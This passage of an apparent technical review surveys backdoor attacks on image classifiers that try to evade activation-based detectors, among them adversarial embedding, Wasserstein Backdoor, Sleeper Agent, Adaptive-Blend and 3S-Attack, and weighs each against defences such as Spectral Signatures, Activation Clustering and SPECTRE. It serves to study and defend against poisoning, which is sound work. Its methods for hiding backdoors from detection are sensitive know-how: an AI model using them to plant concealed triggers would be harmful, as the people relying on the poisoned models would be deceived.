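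With up to 40% of participants malicious, this lowered the attack success rate to as little as 3.9% and kept clean accuracy above 91%. These figures measure the whole system, which can tolerate more false alarms than a filter because it does not delete the samples it flags. False alarms are common because k-means produces a smaller group even in a clean class, so every honest participant also flags clean pictures. The system assumes that malicious participants run the inspection software as instructed.

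## Attacks by those who control training, 2019 to 2022

An attacker who controls training can close the gap that ordinary training leaves between a network's activations on clean and triggered pictures. The attacker can measure the distance between the two sets of activations throughout training and penalise that distance in the loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty along with the classification error.

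An attacker who only poisons data cannot directly shape the activations of the victim's network, because that network does not exist yet. Its activations will depend on the architecture, starting values and objective the victim chooses. The attacker can experiment on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's network, but the two may compute quite different activations. Qi and colleagues list six attacks designed to reduce latent separation, all of which assume control over the whole training process.

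The penalty can leave clean accuracy and attack success almost unchanged, because many different settings of the weights fit the same labels. *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization* (Xia, Niu and colleagues, 2021) added such a penalty to four existing attacks on CIFAR-10. Average clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 90.2%, and the average attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 99.2%. The backdoor therefore works without the gap that detectors rely on, which is largely a by-product of ordinary training.

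Controlling training does not hide a backdoor unless the attacker uses that control to reduce the separation between clean and poisoned activations. Among the attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured, WaNet, BppAttack and DFST all require control of training. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, BppAttack and DFST had silhouette scores about as high as that of BadNets, which only poisons data, and WaNet's was somewhat lower at 0.38. DFST, from *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020), uses training to make the backdoor depend on deep features of the picture instead of shallow ones. Qi and colleagues count it among the six attacks that aim to reduce separation, but averaged over four datasets, it left a larger trace in the activations than BadNets did.

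### Adversarial embedding

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, used a second network to measure the gap. This network, called a discriminator, receives an activation vector and has to decide whether the picture carried the trigger. The two networks train against each other: the discriminator learns to tell clean activations from triggered ones, while the classifier learns to give the right labels and to produce activations that the discriminator gets wrong. The classifier's training minimises

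(classification loss) − λ · (discriminator loss),

where λ sets how much hiding counts relative to accuracy. Tan and Shokri call the method adversarial embedding.

The discriminator is a test in the sense defined earlier, and the training lowers its advantage. A low advantage shows only that one small network failed to distinguish the two distributions while the activations kept changing, so the distributions may still differ. Tan and Shokri show that both networks' losses level off, but they do not report how well a new discriminator would do on the finished network.

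The experiments on adversarial embedding used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, with two common architectures, DenseNet and VGG. The trigger was a small white square on 5% of the training pictures. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, Spectral Signatures left 1.7% of the poisoned samples in the dataset when the activations came from an ordinary backdoored network, and 63.0% when they came from a network with adversarial embedding. After retraining on the filtered data, the attack succeeded 1.1% of the time without adversarial embedding and 97.3% with it. In the other three combinations of network and dataset, the filter left between 47% and 69% of the poisoned samples, and the attack still succeeded at least 89.9% of the time after retraining.

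Activation Clustering did little better. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, the adjusted Rand index fell from 0.979, an almost perfect grouping, to 0.182. After the defender removed one cluster and retrained the model, the attack succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the ordinary backdoor. The test favored the defender, because Tan and Shokri assumed that the defender always removed the cluster with the larger share of poison.

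The Spectral Signatures results also suggest that poisoned and clean samples still differed. Set to remove 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned, the filter removed about 46% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and 69% on traffic signs. Removing samples at random would have left about 54% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and 31% on traffic signs. On traffic signs with DenseNet, the filter left 68.5% of the poison, so it must have removed nearly all the clean pictures. The outlier scores evidently still separated the two groups, but with the poisoned samples closer to the class mean than the clean ones. The filter failed because it removes only samples with high scores. On CIFAR-10 with VGG, by contrast, it removed clean and poisoned samples at similar rates, as Tan and Shokri point out.

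Tan and Shokri also tested adversarial embedding against a pruning method from Neural Cleanse, which removes the neurons whose average activation differs most between clean and triggered inputs. They gave the method the real trigger instead of a reconstructed one. On CIFAR-10 with VGG, pruning removed an ordinary backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. It also removed the backdoor with adversarial embedding, but only by cutting the network's accuracy to about 20%, when guessing would give 10%. This second backdoor had probably come to share neurons with the ordinary task. Making it this resistant to pruning took much longer training than making it evade the two filters. Tan and Shokri left out two of the four combinations because pruning already failed there against the ordinary backdoor.

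Tan and Shokri also built a version of the backdoor aimed only at this pruning method. This version shrinks the activations of the neurons that carry the backdoor, so that pruning selects other neurons first. On traffic signs with DenseNet, pruning had removed the ordinary backdoor and lowered accuracy by about 8%. Against the tailored version, accuracy collapsed and the attack success rate rose. They warn that this tailoring may not transfer to other defences, and developed the discriminator as a more general approach.

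### Wasserstein Backdoor

Two years later, *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, by Doan, Lao and Li, replaced the discriminator with a direct measure of the distance between triggered and clean activations. Tan and Shokri had adapted the network to a fixed trigger, but this attack, Wasserstein Backdoor, also learns its trigger. A generator network adds faint noise to each picture, and the attacker trains it to make the classifier choose the target class while keeping the two sets of activations close.

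The Wasserstein distance treats two sets of points as piles of earth and measures the least distance the earth has to move to turn one pile into the other. On a line, it can be computed by sorting both sets, pairing the points in order and measuring how far each point must move. If clean activations lie at 0, 1 and 2 and triggered ones at 8, 9 and 10, every point moves by 8, so the distance is 8. Doan and colleagues use a version that takes the square root of the average squared move. This version also reflects differences in spread. Triggered activations at −9, 1 and 11 have the same mean as the clean ones, but the distance between the two sets is still about 7.3.

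Points in 512 dimensions cannot be sorted in this way. A common solution is to project both sets onto many random lines, compute the distance on each line and combine the results. A reliable estimate can take thousands of lines, so Doan and colleagues use just one line per class. Each line follows the direction w_c along which the network's final layer computes the score for class c. The penalty is

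R = √( (1/C) Σ W(A · w_c, B · w_c)² ),

where A and B are the sets of clean and triggered activations, W is the distance on a line, and the sum runs over the C classes.

On CIFAR-10, this measure checks only ten of 512 directions. Those ten determine the classifier's answer, but the trigger can leave a trace in other directions. In the toy network described earlier, a cat at (5, 0) and a lorry with the trigger at (0, 5) had the same score for "cat". The two pictures coincide when projected onto the direction of that score, so the distance between them is zero even though the original points are clearly different. Doan and colleagues present a proof that their measure is a valid distance, which would normally mean that only identical distributions are at distance zero. With so few directions, that cannot be true in general.

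Clustering is a better test, because it is not restricted to these ten directions. The table shows the adjusted Rand index for Activation Clustering.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary backdoor | Adversarial embedding | Wasserstein Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 0.038 |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.997 | 0.271 | 0.014 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
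| VGG, traffic signs | 0.997 | 0.642 | 0.101 |

With Wasserstein Backdoor, the clusters were close to random in three cases and only slightly better in the fourth. The comparison with adversarial embedding is less reliable. The figures for the two older attacks match those in Tan and Shokri's earlier paper, so Doan and colleagues seem to have taken them from there. The triggers also differed, with a white square for adversarial embedding and faint learned noise for Wasserstein Backdoor, so the table does not show which penalty works better.

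Doan and colleagues' own comparison isolates the penalty's effect more clearly. Without the penalty, clean and triggered activations formed distinct clusters on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. With it, the clusters overlapped, and the network still had a clean accuracy of 94% on CIFAR-10 and an attack success rate of 99%. They also plotted the Spectral Signatures scores of 5,000 clean and 500 triggered samples and found no clear division, but they did not report how many triggered samples the filter would have removed.

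### What each attack makes similar

Triggered pictures are perfectly hidden only if their activations match those of clean pictures of the target class. The penalties used by Tan and Shokri and by Doan and colleagues instead compare them with clean pictures of all classes. In an attack with a single target, the activations of these two groups can never have the same distribution if the classifier works, because it must give the clean pictures many different labels and the triggered ones the same label. Reducing the penalty may still bring triggered pictures closer to the target class, as the clustering results suggest, but the penalty does not measure that directly.

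Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, pull the activations of every triggered picture towards the average activation vector of the target class. This shrinks the difference in means between triggered and clean pictures, on which the guarantee for Spectral Signatures depends. If the attack succeeded completely, though, the activations of all triggered pictures would sit at a single point with those of clean pictures spread around it, and a defender could detect that difference.

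In *DEFEAT* (2022), Zhao, Chen and colleagues compare each triggered picture with its clean original. They attach small classifiers to late layers of the network and penalise any difference between the class scores they give the two versions. A lorry with the trigger should then still resemble a lorry in the late layers, even though the network finally calls it a cat. This could make the trigger's effect on any one picture harder to notice, but the lorry-like activations might well stand out among those of other pictures labelled "cat".

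Xia and colleagues come closest to the definition of perfect hiding because they compare triggered pictures only with clean pictures of the target class, at three depths in the network. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which subtracts the average similarity of pairs with one member from each set from the average similarity of pairs within the same set. It is close to zero if the two sets have the same distribution. With a suitable measure of similarity, it responds to any difference between the distributions, including differences in spread.

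### Which layers and which detectors

These attacks faced different tests, so their claims of stealth are hard to compare.

| Attack | Layers the penalty covers | Defences in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and Shokri | Last hidden layer | Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, pruning |
| Doan and colleagues | Last hidden layer | Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, Neural Cleanse, STRIP |
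| Zhong and colleagues | Last hidden layer | Frequency detector, Neural Cleanse, pruning |
| Zhao and colleagues | One or more late layers | STRIP, Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning, Neural Attention Distillation |
| Xia and colleagues | Three depths | Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, subspace reconstruction, Neural Cleanse |

None of these tests included SCAn or SPECTRE, although SPECTRE did much better than Spectral Signatures on older attacks. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested a detector that looks for a separate group in the activations, so they have only indirect evidence that their attacks evade such detectors.

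Zhong and colleagues tested their attack by pruning the neurons least active on clean pictures, and found that they could not lower the attack success rate without also losing clean accuracy. When they trained a face-attribute network without the matching penalty, pruning cut the attack success rate to 23% while clean accuracy fell by only about 3 points. The penalty clearly changed how the network stored the backdoor, but pruning does not test whether a clustering method would still have found the triggered pictures. Their frequency detector, which examined the pictures themselves, was only about 50% accurate on this attack because the trigger was so faint. On traffic signs, the trigger changed 0.7% of pixel values, each by a single brightness step.

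The evidence for DEFEAT is similar. When Zhao and colleagues pruned 95% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG network, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, while accuracy on clean images fell to about 60%. They also tried Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains a suspect network on a little clean data with guidance from a second network. On ten classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, this cut BadNets' success rate from 94% to 7%, but DEFEAT's only from 99% to 80%. These results show that DEFEAT resists removal, but not that it is undetectable. Later studies have tested attacks of this kind against stronger pruning and fine-tuning.

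The choice of layer mattered a great deal. Xia and colleagues first measured ordinary backdoored networks at three depths, and at each depth they found large gaps between triggered pictures and clean pictures of the target class. In about 70% of the cases, all three of their distance measures put the triggered pictures further from the clean target class than the nearest other class was. If the target class was cats, for example, a lorry with the trigger was less like a cat by these measures than a clean picture of some other class was.

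They then trained one set of networks with the penalty on only the last hidden layer, and another with it at all three depths. They compared detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of triggered inputs that a detector flags with the share of flagged inputs that are in fact triggered. A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that flags every input scores 0.67 when half the inputs are triggered.

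When the penalty covered only the last hidden layer, the detectors still worked on the earliest of the three layers. On CIFAR-10, Activation Clustering scored 0.96 there and Spectral Signatures 0.99. Subspace reconstruction, which checks how well a few directions learned from clean pictures can reproduce an activation vector, scored 0.87. The gap at this early layer was sometimes larger than it was without the penalty. When the penalty covered all three layers, Activation Clustering scored between 0.55 and 0.65, no better than flagging everything.

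Xia and colleagues conclude that attacks which constrain only the last hidden layer, including adversarial embedding and Wasserstein Backdoor, are not enough. That is plausible but not proven, since they tested their own single-layer version and not the attacks they criticise. Wasserstein Backdoor changes the trigger as well as the network, which could also affect earlier layers. Neural Cleanse, which does not compare activations, could still reconstruct patch triggers from networks that Xia and colleagues trained with their penalty at all three depths, although it worked less well on faces than on CIFAR-10.

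### Whose network computes the activations

With detectors that filter a dataset, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and uses that network's activations. In Tan and Shokri's setup, the defender instead runs the poisoned dataset through the attacker's network, removes suspicious-looking samples, and trains a new network on the rest. The adversarial embedding is in the weights of the attacker's network and not in the dataset, where the poisoned samples are just ordinary pictures with a white square and a false label.

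A defender who trained a fresh network on the same dataset would therefore face an ordinary backdoor. Spectral Signatures would remove nearly all the poison, as it did for the ordinary backdoored networks that Tan and Shokri trained on the same kind of data as a baseline. Retraining after the failed filtering also leaves out the attacker's penalty, so the new network's backdoor should leave a clear trace in its activations. Running the filter again on those activations would probably find most of the remaining poison.

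The test also assumes that the defender has both the attacker's network and the attacker's poisoned data, which is unusual. Zhong and colleagues describe a more typical case, in which a customer uploads training data and a network design to a cloud service and gets back a trained classifier. The service adds the triggers without showing them to the customer, whose own copy of the data is clean, so filtering that copy would find nothing. The customer could avoid the backdoor by training a new network on the clean data, but uses the service to avoid having to train one.

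Hiding the activations of the attacker's network is more useful against a defender who screens inputs while that network is in use, because this defender has no other network and must judge from its activations whether an incoming picture carries a trigger. Xia and colleagues tested this situation with a defender who has the network's weights and about 200 clean pictures, applying the filtering methods to new inputs instead of training data. Their results, and the overlapping clusters of Wasserstein Backdoor, are evidence that an attacker who controls training can defeat the simpler detectors in this setting. These findings do not show that the same triggers would stay hidden in a network that someone else trained.

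Xia and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to conceal a backdoor by supplying only poisoned data. Using a clean, already trained network, they designed a trigger that would give pictures the target label while keeping their activations similar to those of clean pictures. They then poisoned a dataset with this trigger and trained a new network on it in the ordinary way. The new network learned the backdoor, but training led to weights that made the task easier and the backdoor less concealed. They gave no measurements and left the problem for future work, though they believed that an attacker who only supplies data could eventually solve it.

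## What attacks through poisoned data alone have achieved, 2022 to 2025

Most poison-only attacks have aimed to make the poisoned pictures look innocent to a person, an easier goal than that of Xia and colleagues' preliminary attempt. A few have also aimed to make poisoned and clean samples produce similar activations in the victim model.

### Correct labels and hidden triggers

Clean-label attacks usually make small changes to pictures that already belong to the target class. Some also keep the trigger out of the training data, so it first appears when the attacker uses it against the trained network.

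Hidden Trigger, a 2020 attack of this kind, requires the attacker to know which network the victim will start from. It alters pictures of the target class, such as cats, until that network gives them nearly the same activations as pictures of another class, such as dogs, that contain the trigger. The altered pictures still look like cats to a person. If the victim keeps the network fixed and trains only a new final layer, that layer learns to answer "cat" for the altered pictures, and so also for a dog with the trigger, because its activations are similar. An innocent appearance and a correct label are therefore not evidence that a sample is hidden in the semantic domain.

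*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) tested Hidden Trigger against victims who train a network from scratch. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it succeeded 4.1% of the time on average over three architectures, compared with 3.7% for an older clean-label attack. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) found the same weakness when the victim fine-tunes every layer of a pretrained network. With a real tennis ball or phone as the trigger, Hidden Trigger succeeded at most 1.1% of the time. It presumably fails because the victim's training moves the activations that the attacker had brought together.

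Sleeper Agent, Souri and colleagues' own attack, alters pictures of the target class so that training on them pushes the victim network's weights in roughly the direction that would make it misclassify triggered pictures. The attack does not depend on a fixed network. In the same comparison on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 80.5% of the time. On ImageNet, with one training picture in 2,000 altered, it succeeded 44% of the time on one architecture and 41% on another. It works only on triggered pictures from one class the attacker chooses.

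The attacker has to design these changes on a surrogate model, and success depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim. When Souri and colleagues used a single surrogate and the victim had a different architecture, the average success rate was about 30%. Using several surrogates raised it to between 54% and 58%. One attack by Dao and colleagues succeeded 81.5% of the time when surrogate and victim shared an architecture, but at most 0.4% of the time on three other architectures. A mixed group of surrogates restored high success rates on all three convolutional architectures, but that group included each victim's own architecture.

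Clean labels protect poisoned data from a human inspector but give little protection from a detector that examines activations. In the comparison of four detectors described earlier, SPECTRE removed all of the clean-label attack's poison. Spectral Signatures cut Sleeper Agent's success rate from 85% to 37% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Activation Clustering cut the success rate to 15%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 72%, so the filter must have removed many clean pictures too. Dao and colleagues also report that Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE found some of the poison from their attacks, but often flagged many clean pictures with it.

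An attacker who perfectly disguised the training set would still have to disguise the pictures that trigger the backdoor. The training set for Sleeper Agent contains faintly altered cats, but the finished network receives a dog with a small, colourful patch. The two pictures have little in common, and the altered cat's resemblance to other cats does not make the dog's activations resemble a cat's. Souri and colleagues' main test of incoming pictures was STRIP, which let the attack succeed 63% of the time. But STRIP uses only the network's outputs, so its failure is weak evidence about the activations.

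### Triggered pictures that keep their true labels

Qi and colleagues tried to suppress the separation itself. They left the true labels on some of the triggered pictures, such as lorries labelled "lorry". A network that answers "cat" whenever the trigger appears therefore gets some training pictures wrong. To fit all the labels, it has to combine the trigger with the details of each picture, so a poisoned sample's activations should contain more of the picture and less of the trigger.

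This addresses both explanations for latent separability given earlier. The trigger can no longer outweigh everything else, and the network can no longer learn the backdoor as a separate task. But the correctly labelled pictures also weaken the backdoor, so Qi and colleagues used a weaker trigger in the training data than in the inputs that activate the backdoor. They also varied the trigger from one training picture to the next, so that the poisoned samples would scatter instead of forming a compact group.

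They built two attacks this way. Adaptive-Blend modifies Blend, which had left the smallest gap of the six older attacks, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled samples, as percentages averaged over three runs. "Removed" is the share of those samples that the detector found, and "success" is the attack success rate after retraining on the remaining data.

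| Detector | Adaptive-Blend: removed | Adaptive-Blend: success | Adaptive-Patch: removed | Adaptive-Patch: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5 | – | 97.5 |
| Spectral Signatures | 13.3 | 62.0 | 10.0 | 93.1 |
| Activation Clustering | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| SCAn | 0.0 | 78.2 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 6.9 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 94.8 |

SPECTRE had removed between 96% and 100% of the poison in each of the six older attacks. The silhouette scores were also lower, at 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch, compared with 0.26 or more for the older attacks. Clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. The comparison favoured the defender, because Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without random changes to the training images and reported whichever gave better detection.

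The zeros in the table have different causes. Activation Clustering, as Qi and colleagues configured it, removes a cluster only if it contains less than 35% of its class. It removed no samples, clean or poisoned, in these tests, so every cluster must have contained at least 35% of its class. SPECTRE removed 225 samples from the one class it ranked most suspicious. If it had drawn them at random from the target class, six or seven would have been poisoned. It removed no poisoned samples in three runs, which suggests that it usually chose the wrong class, though it may instead have given the poisoned samples unusually low scores.

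Spectral Signatures filters every class, so it avoids that mistake. It removed about 4% of the target class and caught 10% to 13% of the poison, two or three times what random removal would catch. Some separation between poisoned and clean examples evidently remained in the direction it examines, but too little to stop either attack.

Further experiments show that the attacks depend heavily on the correctly labelled pictures to evade defences. When Adaptive-Patch used its triggers without these pictures, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison and SCAn removed 92.0%. When Adaptive-Blend went without them, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison, and the attack's success rate after retraining was 9.1%. The changes to the trigger also mattered. When Qi and colleagues kept the correctly labelled pictures but used the same full trigger in training and at test time, Adaptive-Blend succeeded only 52.1%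 of the time even without a defence, and SPECTRE removed 28.0% of the poison.

TaCT, an attack by Tang and colleagues whose trigger works only on one class, had already left true labels on some triggered pictures. Those pictures come from other chosen classes and train the network not to respond to the trigger there. SPECTRE still removed all of TaCT's poison, even when there were only 50 mislabelled samples. A likely reason is that the network can fit TaCT's data with a simple rule that the trigger on a picture of one particular class means the target label. Qi and colleagues chose at random which triggered pictures would keep their labels, so no such rule fits their data.

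### The limits of adaptive poisoning

Hiding the backdoor made it less reliable. Ordinary Blend succeeded 89.0% of the time and Adaptive-Blend 76.5%. As Qi and colleagues added more correctly labelled pictures, SPECTRE stopped detecting any poison, but the success rate kept falling, to 56.5%. The trade-off is much smaller for an attacker who controls training. Xia and colleagues added a penalty to four attacks, which lowered their average success rate by 0.1 percentage points.

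The attacks also work only when the amount of poison is within a certain range. With 50 mislabelled samples, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 18.1% of the time. With 1,000, the detectors began to find much more of the poison in both attacks. Qi and colleagues explain that when a pattern occurs often enough to become statistically prominent, the network learns a strong signal for it despite the correctly labelled pictures. But using less poison isn't enough to hide an ordinary attack. SPECTRE removed 84.0% of Blend's poison when there were only 50 samples.

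The results also depend on the victim's network, which a poison-only attacker can't choose. On a MobileNet, Spectral Signatures removed about 3% of the poison from either attack, which is no better than chance. On a VGG-16, it removed 59.3% from Adaptive-Blend and 53.3% from Adaptive-Patch. The other three detectors found nothing on either network. Adaptive-Patch's success rate was also lower on VGG-16, at 63.6% before any filtering.

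Qi and colleagues acknowledge as a shortcoming that a linear boundary, fitted knowing which samples were poisoned, still showed a difference between poisoned and clean samples. They leave open whether poisoned data alone can ever remove that difference. They also say that attackers who control training have made the two groups completely indistinguishable, but the tests of those attacks did not establish this.

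All of this evidence concerns training samples, which carry weaker triggers than the inputs that activate the backdoor. Qi and colleagues used STRIP to filter the training data and to screen incoming pictures, setting it to flag about 10% of clean pictures in each case. Against Adaptive-Patch, it flagged 21.3% of the poisoned training samples but 99.9% of the triggered inputs. Using weaker triggers at test time reduced the share of inputs flagged to 35%, but the attack then succeeded only 59.7% of the time. For Adaptive-Blend, STRIP flagged only 7.4% of the triggered inputs, a lower rate than for clean pictures.

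Neural Cleanse also worked much better against Adaptive-Patch than against Adaptive-Blend. It reconstructed enough of Adaptive-Patch's trigger to reduce the success rate to 2.2%, but Adaptive-Blend still succeeded 72.4% of the time. Fine-Pruning had little effect on either, though it also failed against ordinary BadNets in these tests. Retraining with Neural Attention Distillation cut success to 9.5% for Adaptive-Blend and 19.5% for Adaptive-Patch, but lowered clean accuracy by about ten percentage points. An attack can thus be well hidden from detectors that look for a group of poisoned examples in the training data and still be vulnerable to other defences.

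### 3S-Attack

The 3S-Attack, introduced by Yin and colleagues in 2025, is designed to be stealthy in the pixels, the frequencies and the activations at once. The attacker trains a surrogate model on clean data, then uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that most influenced a network's answer, to find the features the surrogate relies on in a picture of the target class. Those features become the trigger. The attacker mixes them faintly into the frequencies of pictures from other classes and gives these pictures the target label. If the target class is "cat", the attacker hopes that a network will process a lorry with a trace of cat features much as it processes a cat.

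The attack succeeded 89.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, 92.4% on CIFAR-100, 94.1% on GTSRB, 96.5% on handwritten digits and 97.4% on Animal-10, a set of larger animal photographs. The main comparison covers success and visibility but not clean accuracy.

3S-Attack changed the pictures only slightly, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 35.7 dB on CIFAR-10. Whether its trigger is less visible than BppAttack's depends on which measurement of BppAttack is used. Yin and colleagues report 20.1 dB for BppAttack on the same dataset, which would make their own trigger far less visible. Tajalli and colleagues measured 40.5 dB, which corresponds to a mean squared change about a hundred times smaller and would make 3S-Attack the more visible of the two. The two groups must have run BppAttack quite differently.

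Yin and colleagues tested six defences, mostly on GTSRB and Animal-10. Four of them failed:

- **STRIP.** The predictions for blended pictures varied about as much for triggered inputs as for clean ones, so no threshold separated the two.
- **Fine-Pruning.** Clean accuracy fell earlier and faster than the attack success rate as the defender removed neurons. The backdoor probably shares neurons with the ordinary task.
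- **A frequency detector.** This classifier, trained on examples of known triggers, flagged 1.5% of triggered pictures on GTSRB and 1.0% on Animal-10. It flagged nearly all pictures from four older attacks but also missed most of those from WaNet.
- **Grad-CAM used as a defence.** The heat maps of triggered pictures highlighted the main object, as they do for clean pictures, and not a suspicious corner.

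The last two failures are limited evidence. Yin and colleagues attribute the frequency detector's failure to a trigger unlike those it was trained on, so it remains unclear how a detector trained on more similar triggers would do. The attack also had an advantage in the heat-map test because it uses Grad-CAM to choose its trigger.

Neural Cleanse flags a class whose anomaly score is above 2. It detected the attack on GTSRB, where the target class scored well above this threshold, but missed it on Animal-10, where the target class scored 1.73, just above a clean class at 1.65. Yin and colleagues suggest that some networks learn small pixel patterns shared by all the poisoned samples, which Neural Cleanse can then reconstruct.

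Activation Clustering, the only one of the six tests that looked for a separate group in the activations, exposed the attack on both datasets. When it split each class in two, the target class had a higher silhouette score than the clean classes. Yin and colleagues concede that differences remain in the deep layers and that their attack does not achieve complete semantic stealth. They did not test SPECTRE, SCAn or Spectral Signatures. Since the simplest clustering method succeeded, there is little reason to expect the attack to evade SPECTRE on the same data.

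### Why a surrogate's attention does not fix the victim's activations

3S-Attack assumes that networks trained on similar data rely on roughly the same parts of a picture. They may well do so, but a heat map contains much less information than an activation vector. It shows which parts of the picture the network relied on, and many different vectors are compatible with the same map. In the toy network described earlier, a cat produced (5, 0) and a lorry with the trigger produced (0, 5). If the whiskers and the trigger were in the same corner of their pictures, both heat maps would highlight that corner, but the vectors would be just as far apart.

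The surrogate and the victim also learn from different data. Yin and colleagues train the surrogate on clean pictures, whereas the victim has to learn that some lorries with faint cat features are "cats" while thousands of other lorries are lorries. Because the cat features are faint, the poisoned pictures still show mostly lorry. To fit both sets of labels, the victim needs a signal that distinguishes the relabelled lorries from the rest, and the trigger is the feature they share. Ordinary training does not push the network to represent this signal in the way it represents a real cat. Yin and colleagues explain their result in much the same way, suggesting that some neurons may learn to detect the trigger and that the attacker cannot control this.

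Differences between the surrogate and the victim's network have also been a problem for other attacks. Souri and colleagues warn that changes to the training data designed on a network trained only on clean data can fit that network too closely. In the experiments by Dao and colleagues, changing the architecture alone made a strong attack nearly useless. Those attacks only had to make the victim's network give the answer the attacker wanted, whereas an attack that hides in the activations must also make the network compute that answer in a particular way.

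Qi and colleagues' method depends less on guessing what the victim's network will compute. The conflicting labels are in the data, so any network that fits the data has to fit them too. This may be why their attacks evaded three of the four detectors on all three architectures they tried. But they could not control how each network fit those labels, as the results on VGG-16 show.

### Which attack came first

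Yin and colleagues describe 3S-Attack as the first attack to be stealthy in the semantic domain using poisoned samples alone. They say that earlier attacks with this property always required control of the training process. They do not cite Qi and colleagues, who published an attack on latent separability that also used only poisoned data two years earlier.

The claim is hard to support under any standard of stealth. If a large reduction in separation is enough, Qi and colleagues were first, and their evidence is stronger because they tested four detectors that examine activations and reported how much poison each one removed. If stealth means that no difference remains, neither their attacks nor 3S-Attack achieves it. 3S-Attack also fails the weaker standard of evading Activation Clustering, which both of Qi and colleagues' attacks met.

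Yin and colleagues also claim to be the first to combine all three domains. The work of Qi and colleagues does not directly challenge this claim, because they did not try to hide their triggers in the frequencies and they acknowledge that their patches may be easy to see. The combination in 3S-Attack is new in that sense, but its semantic part is incomplete.

### Activation Clustering in the two papers

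Yin and colleagues conclude that Activation Clustering is a particularly strong defence and extremely difficult to evade without access to training. However, it completely missed two ordinary attacks, Blend and ISSBA, in earlier tests by Qi and colleagues.

The two groups disagree partly because they used different versions of the detector. Qi and colleagues removed clusters below a certain size and counted the poisoned samples in them. Yin and colleagues compared silhouette scores between classes and checked whether the target class stood out. A class can stand out even if its smaller cluster contains only some of the poisoned samples, and Yin and colleagues do not report how many a defender could have removed. Chen and colleagues had found both cluster size and silhouette score less reliable than reclassification.

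The amount of poison probably matters as well. Qi and colleagues used 150 poisoned samples, or 0.3% of CIFAR-10, in their main tests. Yin and colleagues vary the poisoning rate in a plot of attack success but do not state it for their main results or their tests of defences, so readers cannot tell whether Activation Clustering faced a small or a large group of poisoned samples.

Even a stated poisoning rate would need to be converted to a share of the target class, because these detectors examine one class at a time. If an attacker poisoned 1% of Animal-10, the poison would make up about 9% of an average-sized target class. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes, it would make up about 30% of such a class. Chen and colleagues showed that Activation Clustering works well when at least 10% of a class is poisoned, so detection at rates like these would not be surprising.

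Qi and colleagues also measured the effect of doubling the number of poisoned samples in CIFAR-10 from 150 to 300. The table shows the percentage of them that each detector removed in both cases.

| Attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 99.1 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| Dynamic | 87.8 → 72.3 | 30.6 → 95.7 | 62.9 → 96.3 | 99.8 → 100.0 |
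| CL | 94.4 → 100.0 | 33.3 → 100.0 | 66.7 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| ISSBA | 63.5 → 19.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 91.8 → 97.0 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Blend | 53.8 → 67.0 | 0.0 → 85.3 | 0.0 → 94.7 | 96.4 → 98.7 |

Activation Clustering looks useless against Blend with 150 poisoned samples but fairly good with 300. SCAn's result on Blend changes even more. The amount of poison does not explain every failure, since ISSBA still evaded Activation Clustering completely at 300 samples. Spectral Signatures found a smaller share of the poison in two of the five attacks when the number of poisoned samples doubled.

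The ranking of the detectors also changes with the dataset. On GTSRB, SPECTRE removed all of BadNets' poison but none of the poison from Dynamic, TaCT or Blend. Spectral Signatures, the weakest of the four detectors against several attacks on CIFAR-10, removed 71% to 98% of the poison from those three attacks while discarding about 18% of the clean data. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Activation Clustering and SCAn found no poison even in ordinary attacks, while SPECTRE found all of it.

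The two results on Activation Clustering are therefore compatible. It can detect 3S-Attack on two datasets at an unknown level of poison and miss Blend on another dataset at a low level. It makes sense to call a detector strong or weak only for a particular dataset, network, decision rule and share of poison in the target class. The same limits apply to claims that an attack evades a detector, since the detector might have missed an ordinary backdoor under the same conditions. Qi and colleagues' evidence is convincing largely because they ran ordinary attacks alongside their own, and SPECTRE caught every ordinary attack on CIFAR-10.

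### Too little poison and too much

Low poisoning rates have become more common as attacks have improved. *Poison in the Well* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack on a network's features that succeeds up to 100% of the time with between 0.01% and 0.05% of the data poisoned. Detectors found less than 5% of the poisoned data on average. This may be as much because there were so few poisoned samples as because they resembled clean ones. Comparing the attack with an ordinary one at the same poisoning rate would help to separate the two explanations. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack that succeeded 95.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 with only 20 altered images and no surrogate model.

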